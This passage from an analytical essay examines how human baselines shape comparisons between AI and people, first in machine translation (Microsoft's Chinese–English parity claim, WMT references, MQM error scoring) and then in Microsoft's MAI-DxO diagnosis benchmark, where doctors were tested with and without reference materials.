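| Question | What the raters saw | Preferred human | Tie | Preferred machine |
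|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Single sentences | 41.4% | 9.1% | 49.5% |
| Adequacy | Whole articles | 52.0% | 11.0% | 37.0% |
| Fluency | Single sentences | 51.0% | 17.3% | 31.7% |
| Fluency | Whole articles | 49.5% | 28.5% | 22.0% |

The machine's small lead in adequacy on single sentences was not statistically significant. Human translators led significantly in adequacy on whole articles, and in fluency on both single sentences and whole articles. Microsoft's raters had used a slider to score only meaning, so they did not judge fluency, where human translators had the clearest advantage.

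Reading more of an article can expose a translation mistake that isn't apparent from a single sentence. In an article about a festival in Hong Kong, the human translator wrote "2016 Ullam Cultural Festival" both times, while Combo-6 wrote "2016 Ullambana Cultural Festival" in the opening sentence and "2016 Python Cultural Festival" in the next. Someone who sees only the second sentence, without the Chinese, has no reason to doubt that Hong Kong holds a python festival, but anyone who reads both can tell that one of the names must be wrong. Combo-6 could not keep the name consistent because it translated the second sentence without any record of the first.

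Rating isolated sentences therefore hid a weakness caused by the system's design and gave the translators no credit for having read the whole article. This matters for most uses of a news translation, though perhaps not for translating a street sign or a one-line product review.

The difference between the sentence and article results is based on only a handful of raters. The adequacy figures for single sentences come from just two, because Läubli and colleagues discarded the sentence judgments of two others who had also read in full some of the articles the sentences came from. The discarded judgments were more favourable to the human version, but including them still gives almost a draw, with 184 preferences for the human version and 179 for the machine. The two raters whose sentence judgments counted favoured the machine by 103 to 86 on sentences, but the human version by 49 to 36 on articles.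 This makes context a more convincing explanation than differences between raters. However, the shift came mostly from one of them, as the other still preferred the machine on articles by 26 to 24.

Läubli and colleagues openly assumed that professional translation was still better, and looked for a method sensitive enough to show it. This assumption need not bias the result, since a more sensitive method would also have revealed any advantage the machine had.

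### Errors in the human translations

None of these comparisons measured the quality of the human translations on their own. In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) marked the errors in three translations of 150 sentences from originally Chinese articles: Microsoft's human translation, Combo-6's translation, and a second human translation they had ordered from a different company, which had a native speaker edit the English. One bilingual member of the team marked the errors, with the articles shuffled to hide which translation was which.

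| Errors in 150 sentences | Microsoft's human version | Second human version | Combo-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with at least one error | 81 | 103 | 118 |
| Sentences with a wrong word | 51 | 52 | 85 |
| Sentences with missing content | 22 | 62 | 34 |
| Sentences with words in the wrong order | 1 | 4 | 17 |
| All errors, counting each type once per sentence | 129 | 177 | 237 |

Both professional versions contained fewer errors than the machine's, but neither was close to perfect. Microsoft's translators made an error in more than half of the sentences. The second company's version left out content nearly three times as often as theirs and nearly twice as often as the machine's. For example, it dropped "recently" from a report that executives of the retailer Suning had been meeting Apple. Läubli and colleagues attribute such losses to the editing, which made the English smoother but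 less detailed.

Professional raters confirmed the difference between the companies. On whole articles, they preferred Microsoft's human translation to the second one on adequacy, by 64% to 27%, but had no significant preference on fluency.

Läubli and colleagues then compared the second human version with Combo-6. On whole articles, 50% of the adequacy ratings favoured the human version, 41% favoured the machine, and 9% were ties. The human version's lead was not statistically significant, whereas Microsoft's human version had led significantly, by 52% to 37%. They conclude that heavy editing can make a professional translation indistinguishable from a machine's in accuracy, and recommend against heavily editing translations that will serve as a human baseline.

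That advice is sensible, but this comparison supports it only weakly. Excluding ties, the human version won 58% of the article ratings with Microsoft's translators and 55% with the second company's. A difference of three or four points could easily arise by chance at this sample size, even though only one of the two results is statistically significant.

The ratings of single sentences were inconsistent. The second human version beat the machine by 47% to 35%, a better result than Microsoft's human version had achieved, yet when the two human versions were compared, raters judged Microsoft's to be more adequate on single sentences too. Läubli and colleagues describe the 47% to 35% result as showing no preference, but it would be significant on the sign test they used for the earlier ratings. Differences between the raters who judged each pair may explain the inconsistency, but whatever its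 cause, it is large enough that the adequacy ratings cannot show how much the choice of translation company mattered.

The fluency result is much firmer. Raters preferred the English of the second human version to that of the machine translation by 61% to 18% on articles and 58% to 21% on single sentences. Raters therefore found the human translations more fluent regardless of which company produced them or how much text was shown.

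### How many sentences a tie needs

Graham and colleagues accepted most of these criticisms but also objected to the critics' methods. Both 2018 studies used few raters, who often disagreed, and had them rank translations against one another, a method that WMT had given up partly because it produces low agreement. Graham and colleagues were most concerned about *statistical power*, the probability that a test will detect a difference that exists, because a test with too little power can miss a difference and so seem to support a parity claim like Microsoft's.

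Hassan and colleagues reported at least 1,827 ratings for each system. After removing the planted checks, Graham and colleagues counted 1,629 ratings of only 181 distinct sentences, or nine ratings of each. Nine ratings give a good idea of how raters see a particular sentence, but no information about the other 1,820 sentences in the test. Graham and colleagues argue that the sample size should be the number of distinct sentences.

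Their calculations assume that a machine's translation scores higher than the human one 44% of the time, which is close to the rate in Microsoft's ratings of the originally Chinese sentences. The chance of finding a significant difference then depends on the sample as follows.

| Distinct translations rated | Chance of detecting the difference |
|---|---|
| 55 | 19% |
| 110 | 34% |
| 385 | 82% |

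Microsoft's headline result included 92 sentences originally written in Chinese. A test of that size would miss a human advantage of this kind about two times out of three.

Graham and colleagues make the same criticism of Läubli and colleagues' sample of 55 articles. It has less force there, because low statistical power makes a difference hard to find and Läubli and colleagues found one. But small studies that reach significance tend to exaggerate effects, so the 15-point human lead on articles may be an overestimate.

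Graham and colleagues repeated the comparison on a much larger sample. They recruited 131 crowd workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept only the ratings from workers who passed quality checks, about half of the total. The workers used the same 0-to-100 scale as Microsoft's raters, but they saw only articles originally written in Chinese and rated the sentences in order.

| Translation | Score per sentence | Distinct sentences | Score per article | Distinct articles |
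|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, from scratch | 80.3 | 902 | 78.9 | 114 |
| Human, correcting Google Translate | 76.6 | 904 | 77.5 | 107 |
| Combo-6 | 76.5 | 863 | 76.0 | 106 |

The translators who worked from scratch scored significantly higher than the machine on individual sentences. The workers also gave each article a single score, and those scores did not differ significantly. Graham and colleagues had expected this with so few articles, and they rightly do not treat it as evidence of parity.

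This rerun is the strongest single piece of evidence against Microsoft's claim, though its result probably owes more to the larger number of sentences than to the added context. Human translations led by about 0.14 standard deviations in Microsoft's ratings of originally Chinese sentences and by 0.11 in the rerun. These figures are only roughly comparable, because the workers in each test saw different competing translations, but the lead clearly did not grow. It became statistically significant because Graham and colleagues rated about ten times as many sentences.

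### What caused the reversal

The table shows the ratings of accuracy or overall quality for Microsoft's from-scratch human translation and Combo-6. The translations are the same in every row.

| Raters | Source text | What the raters saw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | Mixed | Single sentences | Tie |
| Crowd workers | Originally Chinese | Single sentences | Human ahead, significantly in one of two analyses |
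| Professionals | Originally Chinese | Single sentences | No significant difference |
| Professionals | Originally Chinese | Sentences with neighbouring Chinese | Human significantly ahead |
| Non-professionals | Originally Chinese | Sentences with neighbouring Chinese | No significant difference |
| Professionals | Originally Chinese | Whole articles | Human significantly ahead |
| Crowd workers | Originally Chinese | Sentences in article order | Human significantly ahead |

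The source text is the most likely cause of the reversal. Separating the two halves of the test turned Microsoft's tie into a human lead, even though the raters, translations and instructions stayed the same. Context probably contributed too, since the raters in Läubli and colleagues' study favoured the human version more when they read whole articles, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

Professional raters were neither necessary nor sufficient for finding that the human translations were better. Crowd workers preferred the human version when Graham and colleagues gave them enough text originally written in Chinese, and experienced professionals found no significant difference in adequacy when they saw only single sentences. Läubli and colleagues still recommend professionals, because the non-professionals in Toral and colleagues' study seemed to overlook subtler differences between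 translations. Later studies in which experts mark individual errors are better evidence of what professional raters add.

English-to-Czech results offer some support for the importance of text and context. At WMT in 2018, raters scored one system above the human translation, though the organisers warned against calling this parity. In 2019 the organisers used only text originally written in English and showed raters more context, and the same system scored significantly below the human translation. According to Läubli and colleagues, the human lead on standardized scores was 11% to 22% for isolated sentences, 24% for sentences shown in context and 39% for whole documents. The articles also changed between the two years, so the results aren't strictly comparable.

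Better human translations did not contribute to the reversal, because every rating in the table used the ones Microsoft had bought. But the choice of human translation could have changed the result about as much as the choice of text did. On the 92 originally Chinese sentences in Microsoft's ratings, Combo-6 scored 64.3. The translators who worked from scratch scored 67.1, those who corrected Google's output scored 64.1, and the translation supplied with the WMT test scored 61.1. The machine was 2.8 points behind, level or 3.2 points ahead, depending on the comparison group. The sample is too small for any of these differences to be significant, but in the rerun Combo-6 was also level with the translators who corrected machine output and clearly behind those who worked from scratch.

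## Translation since 2019: expert raters and faulty human references

For each test, WMT obtains a human translation called the *reference*. Automatic scoring programs compare the machines' output with it, and raters often score it alongside that output. In 2019 raters scored an English-to-German system from Facebook significantly above the reference. Translated source text had explained Microsoft's tie, but it could not explain this result because the 2019 texts were originally written in English. The raters or the reference could still be at fault, and later research has examined both.

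### Counting errors instead of giving a score

The 2019 raters gave each translation an overall score from 0 to 100. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), raters mark each error and record its type and severity. A major error adds 5 points, a minor error 1, a minor punctuation error 0.1, and a passage that doesn't translate the original at all 25, so lower totals are better.

Suppose one translation wrongly refers to a python festival in Hong Kong (a major error), contains one awkward phrase and misplaces a comma. It scores 5 + 1 + 0.1 = 6.1. A second translation gets the festival right but has five awkward phrases, so it scores 5 and wins, because lower scores are better. If a major error added only 3 points, as in one study described below, the first would score 4.1 and win instead. The method makes raters justify their scores, but someone still has to decide how many awkward phrases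 equal one major error.

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators use MQM to rate translations from the top WMT 2020 systems in two language pairs, with the whole document in view. The translators' ranking differed substantially from that of WMT's crowd workers, and the translators clearly preferred the human translations. Some automatic metrics also did better than the crowd workers. These results are a good reason to distrust rankings of strong systems based on non-expert scores, though Freitag and colleagues did not re-rate the 2019 translations.

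More recent evidence also suggests that ordinary raters miss many errors. Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, had professional linguists mark errors in 600 English-to-Russian translations from WMT 2024 and 2025. A second expert found 47% of the errors that a first had marked, whereas WMT's own annotators found 12%. For serious errors, the figures were 65% and 27%. The experts followed a more detailed procedure, which probably accounts for some of the difference. Still, raters who overlook most serious errors will find it hard to tell a good translation from a very good one, and experts who find only about half of each other's errors will sometimes have the same trouble.

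### The reference's rank from 2022 to 2024

WMT has since run its own MQM evaluations, which include the human reference as an entry. Kim, Park and Kim (2026) collected the results for 2022 to 2024 in *REBEAL*. According to the paper's subtitle, human references "are no longer the best translation". In the table, a segment is a sentence or short passage. Two of the tests had two references.

| Test | Reference's rank | Reference segments with an error | Reference's MQM score | Best machine's MQM score |
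|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 English–German | 1st and 3rd of 16 | 30% and 36% | 0.64 and 0.91 | 0.79 |
| 2022 English–Russian | 1st of 16 | 41% | 1.22 | 1.47 |
| 2022 English–Chinese | 1st of 13 | 86% | 1.42 | 1.57 |
| 2023 English–German | 1st of 13 | 59% | 3.09 | 3.81 |
| 2023 Hebrew–English | 1st of 13 | 30% | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| 2023 Chinese–English | 12th of 16 | 87% | 4.86 | 2.10 |
| 2024 English–German | 6th and 9th of 19 | 42% and 48% | 1.96 and 2.23 | 1.69 |
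| 2024 English–Spanish | 8th of 15 | 19% | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| 2024 Japanese–Chinese | 2nd of 15 | 32% | 1.38 | 1.25 |

A reference came first in five of the six tests in 2022 and 2023 and in none of the three in 2024. These counts may overstate the change, because a single human translation has to beat a dozen or more machines to come first. If the reference and five machines were equally good in each 2024 test, and better than everything else, the reference would still miss first place in all three tests 58% of the time by chance.

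In the Japanese–Chinese test, the reference trailed the best machine by 0.13 points per segment, or about 15 major errors over some 560 segments. With only one rater per segment, that gap could easily be chance. The Spanish gap was 0.43 points per segment, equivalent to more than 50 major errors over about 620 segments. Seven machines finished ahead of the Spanish reference, which is unlikely to be chance.

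The share of segments with errors is a poor guide to whether people or machines translated better. The Spanish reference had the lowest share in the table but came eighth, while the 2022 Chinese reference had errors in 86% of its segments and came first. Three raters, rather than the usual one, marked each segment of that Chinese test, which gave them more chances to find errors. Kim and colleagues accept that the percentages partly reflect how strict the raters were, and that scores from different tests are not comparable.

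### Junior and senior translators

A reference's rank also depends on who translated it. Yan, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking GPT-4 against Human Translators*, compared a late-2023 version of GPT-4 with junior, intermediate and senior translators. A junior might be a graduate student with a year or two in the industry, and an intermediate translator might have three to five years' experience. Senior translators had at least ten years' experience and an advanced certificate. The study covered eight tasks of 200 sentences each, and expert annotators marked the errors without knowing who had produced each translation.

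Overall, GPT-4 made slightly more major errors than the junior and intermediate translators and about twice as many as the senior translators. The results for individual languages follow this pattern less closely. The table shows the sum of the accuracy and fluency error scores, averaged over both directions of translation.

| Languages | GPT-4 | Junior | Intermediate | Senior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
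| English and Russian | 29.9 | 25.7 | 29.9 | 30.0 |
| Chinese and English | 64.6 | 70.2 | 60.6 | 20.0 |
| Chinese and Hindi | 67.2 | none | 81.9 | 60.6 |

The seniors' large lead comes almost entirely from translation between Chinese and English. Between English and Russian, the senior translators did no better than GPT-4, and the juniors did best. Yan and colleagues seem to have had only one translator at each level for each task, so the scores on a task may reflect the three individuals more than their levels. The translators worked for Lan-Bridge, a translation company that assigned their levels and employed two of the paper's authors.

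Even experts found it hard to choose between whole translations. In a preliminary round, six of them compared GPT-4's and a professional's translations of 40 passages. On average, they preferred the professional's translation for about 25 passages, but only one of the six had a statistically significant preference. Some pairs of experts agreed no more often than chance.

Yan and colleagues barred the translators from using machine translation or GPT models, because they had found that working translators now rely heavily on both. The ban kept machine output out of the human translations. But the human baseline therefore describes unaided translators, who are becoming rare, rather than the service a client would buy.

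GPT-4 is long obsolete, so the study's lasting finding is how much professional translators differ. In Chinese and English, replacing a senior translator with an intermediate one tripled the human error score, which would have moved GPT-4 from far behind the human to roughly level.

### What a faulty reference does to automatic metrics

Many automatic metrics score a machine translation by how closely it matches a human reference, so an error in the reference can lower the score of a correct translation. If the human translator left out a word, for example, a machine translation that includes it could score lower. These metrics also can't show that a machine translation is better than the reference, because the reference always matches itself perfectly.

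Kim and colleagues planted seven kinds of error in human reference translations from English into German, Chinese and Korean to test how the errors affected metrics' scores. They left the machine translations being scored unchanged. The hardest error to catch was a wrong name, such as Pablo Picasso in place of the painter Vicente Siso. The two best metrics, both trained on human ratings, gave the machine translation a higher score when the reference contained the wrong name in 23% and 27% of segments. When these metrics were used to rank nine translation systems, they reversed the order of one to three of the 36 pairs.

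A simpler metric, chrF, counts the strings of characters that two texts share. It gave a higher score with the wrong name in 98% of segments, by 43 points out of 100 on average. The name alone is unlikely to explain this, since changing a name shouldn't make the rest of a sentence match better. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made the swaps and may also have reworded the references so that they read more like machine output.

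Kim and colleagues then tried a reference with real errors, from the 2024 English–German test. Scores were lower where the reference was wrong, but a metric that doesn't use the reference also gave lower scores there. Some of those segments were evidently just harder, so the result doesn't show how much real errors lower scores.

The reference may not need to be human when the aim is to rank machines against one another. In *In the Blind*, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) assembled substitute references from machine translations. They ranked 30 systems by chrF and compared the order with that of human raters, using a correlation on which 1 means an identical order. The correlation was 0.83 with the substitutes as the reference and 0.82 with a human translation made from scratch. The exception was GPT-5.5, which had supplied 23% of the substitutes. It ranked first when scored against the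 full set of substitutes, but the raters ranked it eighth.

### Two human entries at WMT 2026

In 2026, WMT raters scored human translations made from scratch and others made by *post-editing*, or correcting a machine's output. The raters marked errors and then gave each translation a score from 0 to 100. Six language pairs included human translations: English into German, Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese; Czech into German; and Chinese into Japanese.

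Kanojia and colleagues, who had entered their substitute references in the contest, recalculated the results for 44 entries. The from-scratch translations came first, which seems to contradict Kim and colleagues' subtitle. Post-editing came eighth when every segment counted equally and second when every document did. The post-editors did relatively well on speech, which gets far more weight when documents count equally, because each video transcript counted as a single segment while a software document could contain 37.

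First place makes the from-scratch translators look better than they were, though, because most machines also had to translate in the other ten language pairs. The segments the translators worked on seem to have been easier, or their raters more generous, since Kanojia and colleagues' own entry averaged 78.0 on those segments and 75.8 overall.

That entry allows a fairer, if indirect, comparison, because raters scored it on the same segments as the human translations and on the same segments as six of the strongest machines. The table shows how far the human translations and the machines were ahead of it. The last column averages the six machines' leads across all 16 language pairs, with the figures for speech and other material calculated from the published breakdown.

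| Material | From scratch | Post-edited | Six strong machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| All segments | 5.7 points | 5.8 points | 5.9 points |
| Speech | 14.3 | 19.5 | 14.3 |
| Everything else | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.9 |

By this measure, the from-scratch translators were level with the machines, both on speech and on everything else. In only the six pairs with human entries, the machines led overall by about 5.3 points, so the two sides were still practically equal. Counting by document would put the from-scratch translators 2 or 3 points ahead. The comparison is rough because the segments differ from column to column, but it is a better guide than the ranking.

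The post-editors' lead on speech may be partly due to video. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the previous year's contest, the translators who wrote the references could consult the accompanying images and video. Machines could use them too, but not all did. On news, where such help matters less, Kanojia and colleagues' patchwork of machine translations matched the post-editors, and on software it matched the translators who worked from scratch.

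An automatic judge entered in a companion contest reversed the order of the two human entries. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports an average rank of 1.3 for post-editing, the best of any entry, and 13.3 for translation from scratch. If WMT had relied on this judge, the from-scratch translators would have finished in the middle of the ranking. Post-editing may have produced more polished text, or the judge, a language model working without a reference, may give higher scores to translations that stay close to the structure of the original, as post-edited ones tend to.

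### A test that its own translators set

Ordinary news and software text may be too easy to show where good translators still outperform machines. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) built the Last Translation Benchmark from texts that machines tend to mistranslate. Its first version has 3,456 examples in 109 languages. A contributor supplies a text, a correct translation and one or more rules that any correct translation must satisfy. An example qualifies only if the contributor's translation passes and at most two of about ten machines do. A second contributor checks that an expert translator could reasonably be expected to pass.

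One example reads "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The usual Czech word for a nurse is feminine, and the rule forbids using it here because the men's record implies that these nurses are men. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used the feminine word.

On a selection of 911 text examples, most of the automatic checkers passed about 99% of the contributors' translations and about 40% of those by the best machine, Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures can't be used to compare people with machines, because both result from how the benchmark selects its examples. Zouhar and colleagues therefore asked 22 other people, fluent in the relevant languages, to score translations of 317 examples, first without seeing the rules and then with them.

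| Translation | Score without the rules | Score with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor's | 81.4 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.0 | 68.1 |
| Google Translate | 39.4 | 27.7 |

The contributors' lead over Gemini grew from 4 points to 23 once the raters knew what to look for. Some raters had presumably fallen into the same traps as the machines, which is a failure of readout in the sense used for Turing tests. But the rules also steer raters towards exactly the mistakes the machines made and the contributor avoided. The contributors' real advantage on these texts is probably between the two figures.

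The contributors chose the texts and knew where the traps were, an advantage that no working translator has. When Zouhar and colleagues included the rules in the machines' instructions, the average pass rate rose from 7% to 90%. The machines could usually translate the texts correctly but had failed to detect the traps. A professional translating the text about the nurses on an ordinary working day might miss the trap too. The benchmark has no fair human baseline, which would require translators who see each text for the first time and get no warning.

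### Overtaken, or poorly represented?

The reference's rank may have declined because machines have overtaken professional translators, or because the references are hurried or second-rate work and a careful translator would still beat the machines. The ranks alone can't show which, because either explanation would produce the same table. Having a better translator write the references could help distinguish them, since this should narrow the gap but not close it if machines are ahead of the profession.

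Some references were clearly poor. In 2023 the Chinese–English reference finished 12th, with more than twice the best machine's error score, while references came first in the other two tests. The work of Yan and colleagues' senior translators shows how much better professional translation between those languages can be. In German, the two 2024 references differed by 0.27 points, exactly the gap between the better one and the best machine, so another improvement of that size would have brought a human translation level with the machine. These results don't show that haste was the cause, since an inexperienced translator with plenty of time could get the same scores.

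The English–Spanish results are the strongest evidence that machines are ahead. Raters found an error in fewer than one in five segments of the 2024 human reference, so it is very unlikely to have been careless work, yet half of the machines still beat it. The reference would have needed nearly four-fifths fewer error points to match the best machine. The Russian results are weaker evidence for the same conclusion, since senior translators with ten years' experience had no advantage over GPT-4.

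For the six language pairs in the 2026 contest, neither explanation fits well, because translators working from scratch were about level with the strongest machines. As far as anyone has reported, the human translations were ordinary commissioned work, so a senior translator with more time might well have beaten the machines. WMT's raters may also have missed serious errors in both the human and machine translations, and nobody knows which side a stricter count would favour.

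The kind of text probably matters at least as much as the language. Machines are at or near the level of commissioned translators on news and software text. People are most likely to stay ahead where a translation depends on a pun, an implied fact or something visible only in an accompanying video. However, the evidence comes mainly from texts that contributors chose because machines fail on them.

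Researchers could test this directly with a fairly simple experiment. They could give the same new texts to several translators of known seniority, randomly assign each text a normal or generous deadline, and have professionals mark the errors in the human translations and in those of current machines. If the generous deadline closed the gap, the problem would be how people commission references. If senior translators with ample time still did worse, the machines would really be better.

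## Diagnosis: doctors tested with and without their usual resources

Yan and colleagues stopped their translators from using software that most translators rely on at work. Researchers who compare doctors with AI must also decide what to allow, since doctors normally look things up but might find the answer to a published case with a quick search. Microsoft has now tested doctors both ways. They solved 20% to 22% of a set of very hard cases without reference materials and 36% with them. Microsoft's system scored between 80% and 86% throughout, so its advantage shrank from about four times the doctors' accuracy to a little over twice.

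### A hard case, revealed piece by piece

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested the system, called the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator or MAI-DxO, on a simulation built from 304 cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The journal published them between 2017 and 2025 as clinicopathological conferences, a teaching format in which doctors work through a puzzling illness before learning the confirmed diagnosis. The cases ranged from common conditions, such as Covid-19 pneumonia, to very rare ones, such as a newborn's low blood sugar caused by a tumour.

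Here the diagnostician, a doctor or an AI, starts with two or three sentences about the case, whereas earlier studies usually presented such cases whole. One case begins with a 29-year-old woman in hospital with a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around a tonsil. Antibiotics have not helped. The diagnostician can then ask questions, order tests, or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case.

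A language model called the Gatekeeper answers the questions. It has the full case file, including the diagnosis, but is instructed to release only what a real doctor would learn from each question or test. For example, it gives a result when asked for a specific blood test, but not when asked vaguely for "blood work".

In pilot runs, people and models often asked for information the journal had not published. At first the Gatekeeper replied that the result was not available, which gave the diagnostician a clue that the request was not leading toward the diagnosis. Nori and colleagues therefore had it invent a plausible result that fitted the rest of the case, without marking it as invented. A panel of doctors reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies, flagged eight as possible problems, and agreed that none of them gave away the diagnosis.

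The simulation also keeps a running bill, mainly to discourage diagnosticians from ordering every scan available. A run of questions counts as one doctor's visit and costs $300. Ordering a test ends the visit, so someone who asks five questions, orders a blood test and then asks two more is charged for two visits and the test. A program converts each order into standard US medical billing codes and looks up the price that one large US health system charged in 2023.

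Another language model, OpenAI's o3, compares the final diagnosis with the published one and scores it from 1 to 5, and only scores of 4 and 5 count as correct. An answer that names the right disease but misses a secondary detail gets 4 if treatment would stay largely the same. An answer in the right general category that gets the cause or the site wrong gets 3.

o3 also powered the main version of MAI-DxO, so it was grading its own answers. This doesn't seem to have helped the system. Microsoft's own doctors graded 112 of the diagnoses, half from people and half from MAI-DxO, and disagreed with o3's grades on five, four of which they thought were too strict.

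MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and another chooses up to three tests that would best distinguish between them. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and a fifth checks the panel's work for consistency.

Nori and colleagues describe a patient who fell ill in hospital during treatment for alcohol withdrawal. Without the panel, o3 focused on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and gave a wrong diagnosis. Its workup cost $3,431. MAI-DxO considered early on what a patient might swallow in a hospital and asked about hand sanitizer, which the patient had drunk. Its workup cost $795.

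### Generalists without a search engine

For the human baseline, Nori and colleagues recruited 21 doctors in the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen were primary care doctors and four were generalists working in hospitals. The doctors typed their questions to the same Gatekeeper, with no limit on time or tests. Nori and colleagues told them not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information.

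The ban was reasonable because the cases are online, so a doctor who searched for the symptoms might have found the published answer. Some search engines also show AI-written summaries, which would have mixed a language model's output into the human baseline, as happened with the online workers who summarised medical abstracts.

| | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
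| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, low-cost setting | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The doctors attempted only the 56 most recent cases, while the AI figures cover all 304. The AI systems tended to do slightly better on those 56 than on the full set, so the mismatch doesn't explain the gap. MAI-DxO also solved four times as many cases as the doctors for less money, so the doctors didn't do worse because they were saving money. The best doctor scored 41%, below GPT-4o.

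The doctors and the AI nominally worked under the same conditions, with the same opening sentences, the same Gatekeeper and no outside help. But a ban on looking things up hardly affects a language model, which can still draw on the enormous amount of medical text it was trained on. The ban puts a family doctor at a serious disadvantage if they half remember a rare tumour syndrome and would normally spend two minutes checking it.

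The doctors were also working outside their usual job. A primary care doctor who suspects an unusual cancer refers the patient to an oncologist rather than trying to name the subtype. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this and write that nobody should expect a single doctor to master the full range of these cases. They also ask whether such a system should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital team. That question is especially relevant to their 85.5% score, which came from several simulated panels whose answers a further panel combined, while each doctor worked alone.

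A team of doctors could solve many more cases than one doctor alone. Suppose three doctors each have a 20% chance of solving a case, their chances are independent, and a fourth always recognises the right answer if one of them proposes it. Together they would solve 49% of cases (1 − 0.8³). Real generalists would gain less, since a case that baffles one will probably baffle the others. Adding the right specialist should help far more, but Nori and colleagues did not test that.

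The doctors' effort is harder to assess. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on a case and completed about 36 cases each, which is about seven hours of work. Nori and colleagues asked them to finish as many cases as possible, which encouraged them to work fast, and never told them whether their diagnoses were right. Doctors who spent more on tests tended to be more accurate, so some of the others may have stopped too soon. Still, the doctors would have had to be extremely careless for that to explain a gap of 60 points.

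### What changed in the peer-reviewed version

*Science* published the peer-reviewed version on 22 October 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reported that the tool was "more than twice as accurate" as general physicians. Anyone who remembered the "four times" figure from the year before might have thought the system had got worse or the doctors were better.

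EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the doctors scored 22% on the journal cases without references and 36% with textbooks and online references. The 22% is close to the preprint's 19.9%, and chance could easily produce the difference. The 36% is new, and it became the main baseline. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026), for example, compares the system's 83% with the 36% of doctors "who could consult reference materials".

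| Comparison | Doctors | MAI-DxO | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, no references | 19.9% | 79.9% | 4.0 |
| 2026, no references | 22% | 83% | 3.8 |
| 2026, with references | 36% | 83% | 2.3 |

The fall from 4.0 to 2.3 therefore comes from the human side, almost entirely from letting the doctors look things up. The comparison still used generalists and included no specialist teams. Nori and colleagues had listed the ban on references as a limitation in their preprint, so allowing references was an obvious condition to add.

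If the same doctors, or doctors assigned at random, worked under both conditions, the whole 14-point gain can be attributed to the references. If the second group was recruited separately, some of the gain may reflect more skilful or more patient doctors. Doctors allowed to search may also find the published case or read an AI-written summary at the top of a search page, which the ban was meant to prevent. Either would make the open-book score of 36% too high as a measure of what doctors can do with ordinary references. But 36% is surely a better estimate than 22% of how doctors perform in practice, where they can consult references.

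The system had changed too. Microsoft now got its best results with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, according to the Ukrainian news report *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026). The report attributes much of the improvement across versions to stronger underlying models, not to the simulated panel. This is consistent with the preprint, in which o3 alone scored 78.6% and the standard panel raised this only to 81.9%, though it cut the cost by 40%.

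One of the preprint's safeguards is also weaker for newer models. Nori and colleagues held back the 56 most recent cases partly because most had appeared after the models' training ended, so the models could not have memorised the answers. A model trained later may have seen them. But if it had memorised many of the answers, the score should have been well above the 2025 figure of 85.5%, and it was not.

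The *Science* paper added a second set of cases from an emergency department, chosen to be more typical. MAI-DxO scored 80% on these and the doctors 47%. Its lead was 33 points, compared with 47 points over doctors with references on the journal cases and 61 over those without. The system did about equally well on both sets, while the doctors did much better on illnesses closer to those they usually see. When a journal selects cases because they puzzle doctors, it in effect lowers the human baseline. The Last Translation Benchmark instead puts machines at a disadvantage, because it collects sentences that they get wrong.

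### Doctors with search, and doctors with a model

An earlier study of the same series of journal cases, *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), also measured how much references help clinicians. It showed 20 clinicians 302 cases in full and asked for up to ten possible diagnoses. Each clinician first answered unaided, then revised the list with one of two randomly assigned sets of resources: search engines and standard medical resources, or those plus AMIE, a Google language model adapted for diagnosis.

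| Who answered | Right diagnosis among the ten |
|---|---|
| Clinicians, unaided | 33.6% |
| Clinicians with search | 44.4% |
| Clinicians with search and AMIE | 51.7% |
| AMIE alone | 59.1% |

Search raised the share of clinicians' lists that included the correct diagnosis from about a third to 44%, a gain similar to the one in Microsoft's test. Part of the gain may come from having a second look, since everyone answered unaided first. The unaided clinicians had an easier task than Microsoft's doctors, with all the evidence in front of them and ten guesses instead of one, yet about two-thirds of their lists missed the diagnosis. This suggests that the doctors' low scores in Microsoft's simulation had more to do with the difficulty of the cases than with the unfamiliar chat window or the step-by-step format.

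AMIE alone also did better than clinicians who had AMIE to help them. The same thing happened, on quite different cases, in a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. They recruited 50 doctors in family, internal and emergency medicine, of whom 26 were fully qualified attending physicians and 24 were residents, who are still in specialist training. Half could use their usual resources, such as medical reference sites or a search engine, but no language model. The other half could also use GPT-4. Everyone had an hour for up to six written cases from a collection based on real patients. The cases had never been published, so neither a search nor a model's memory could supply the answers.

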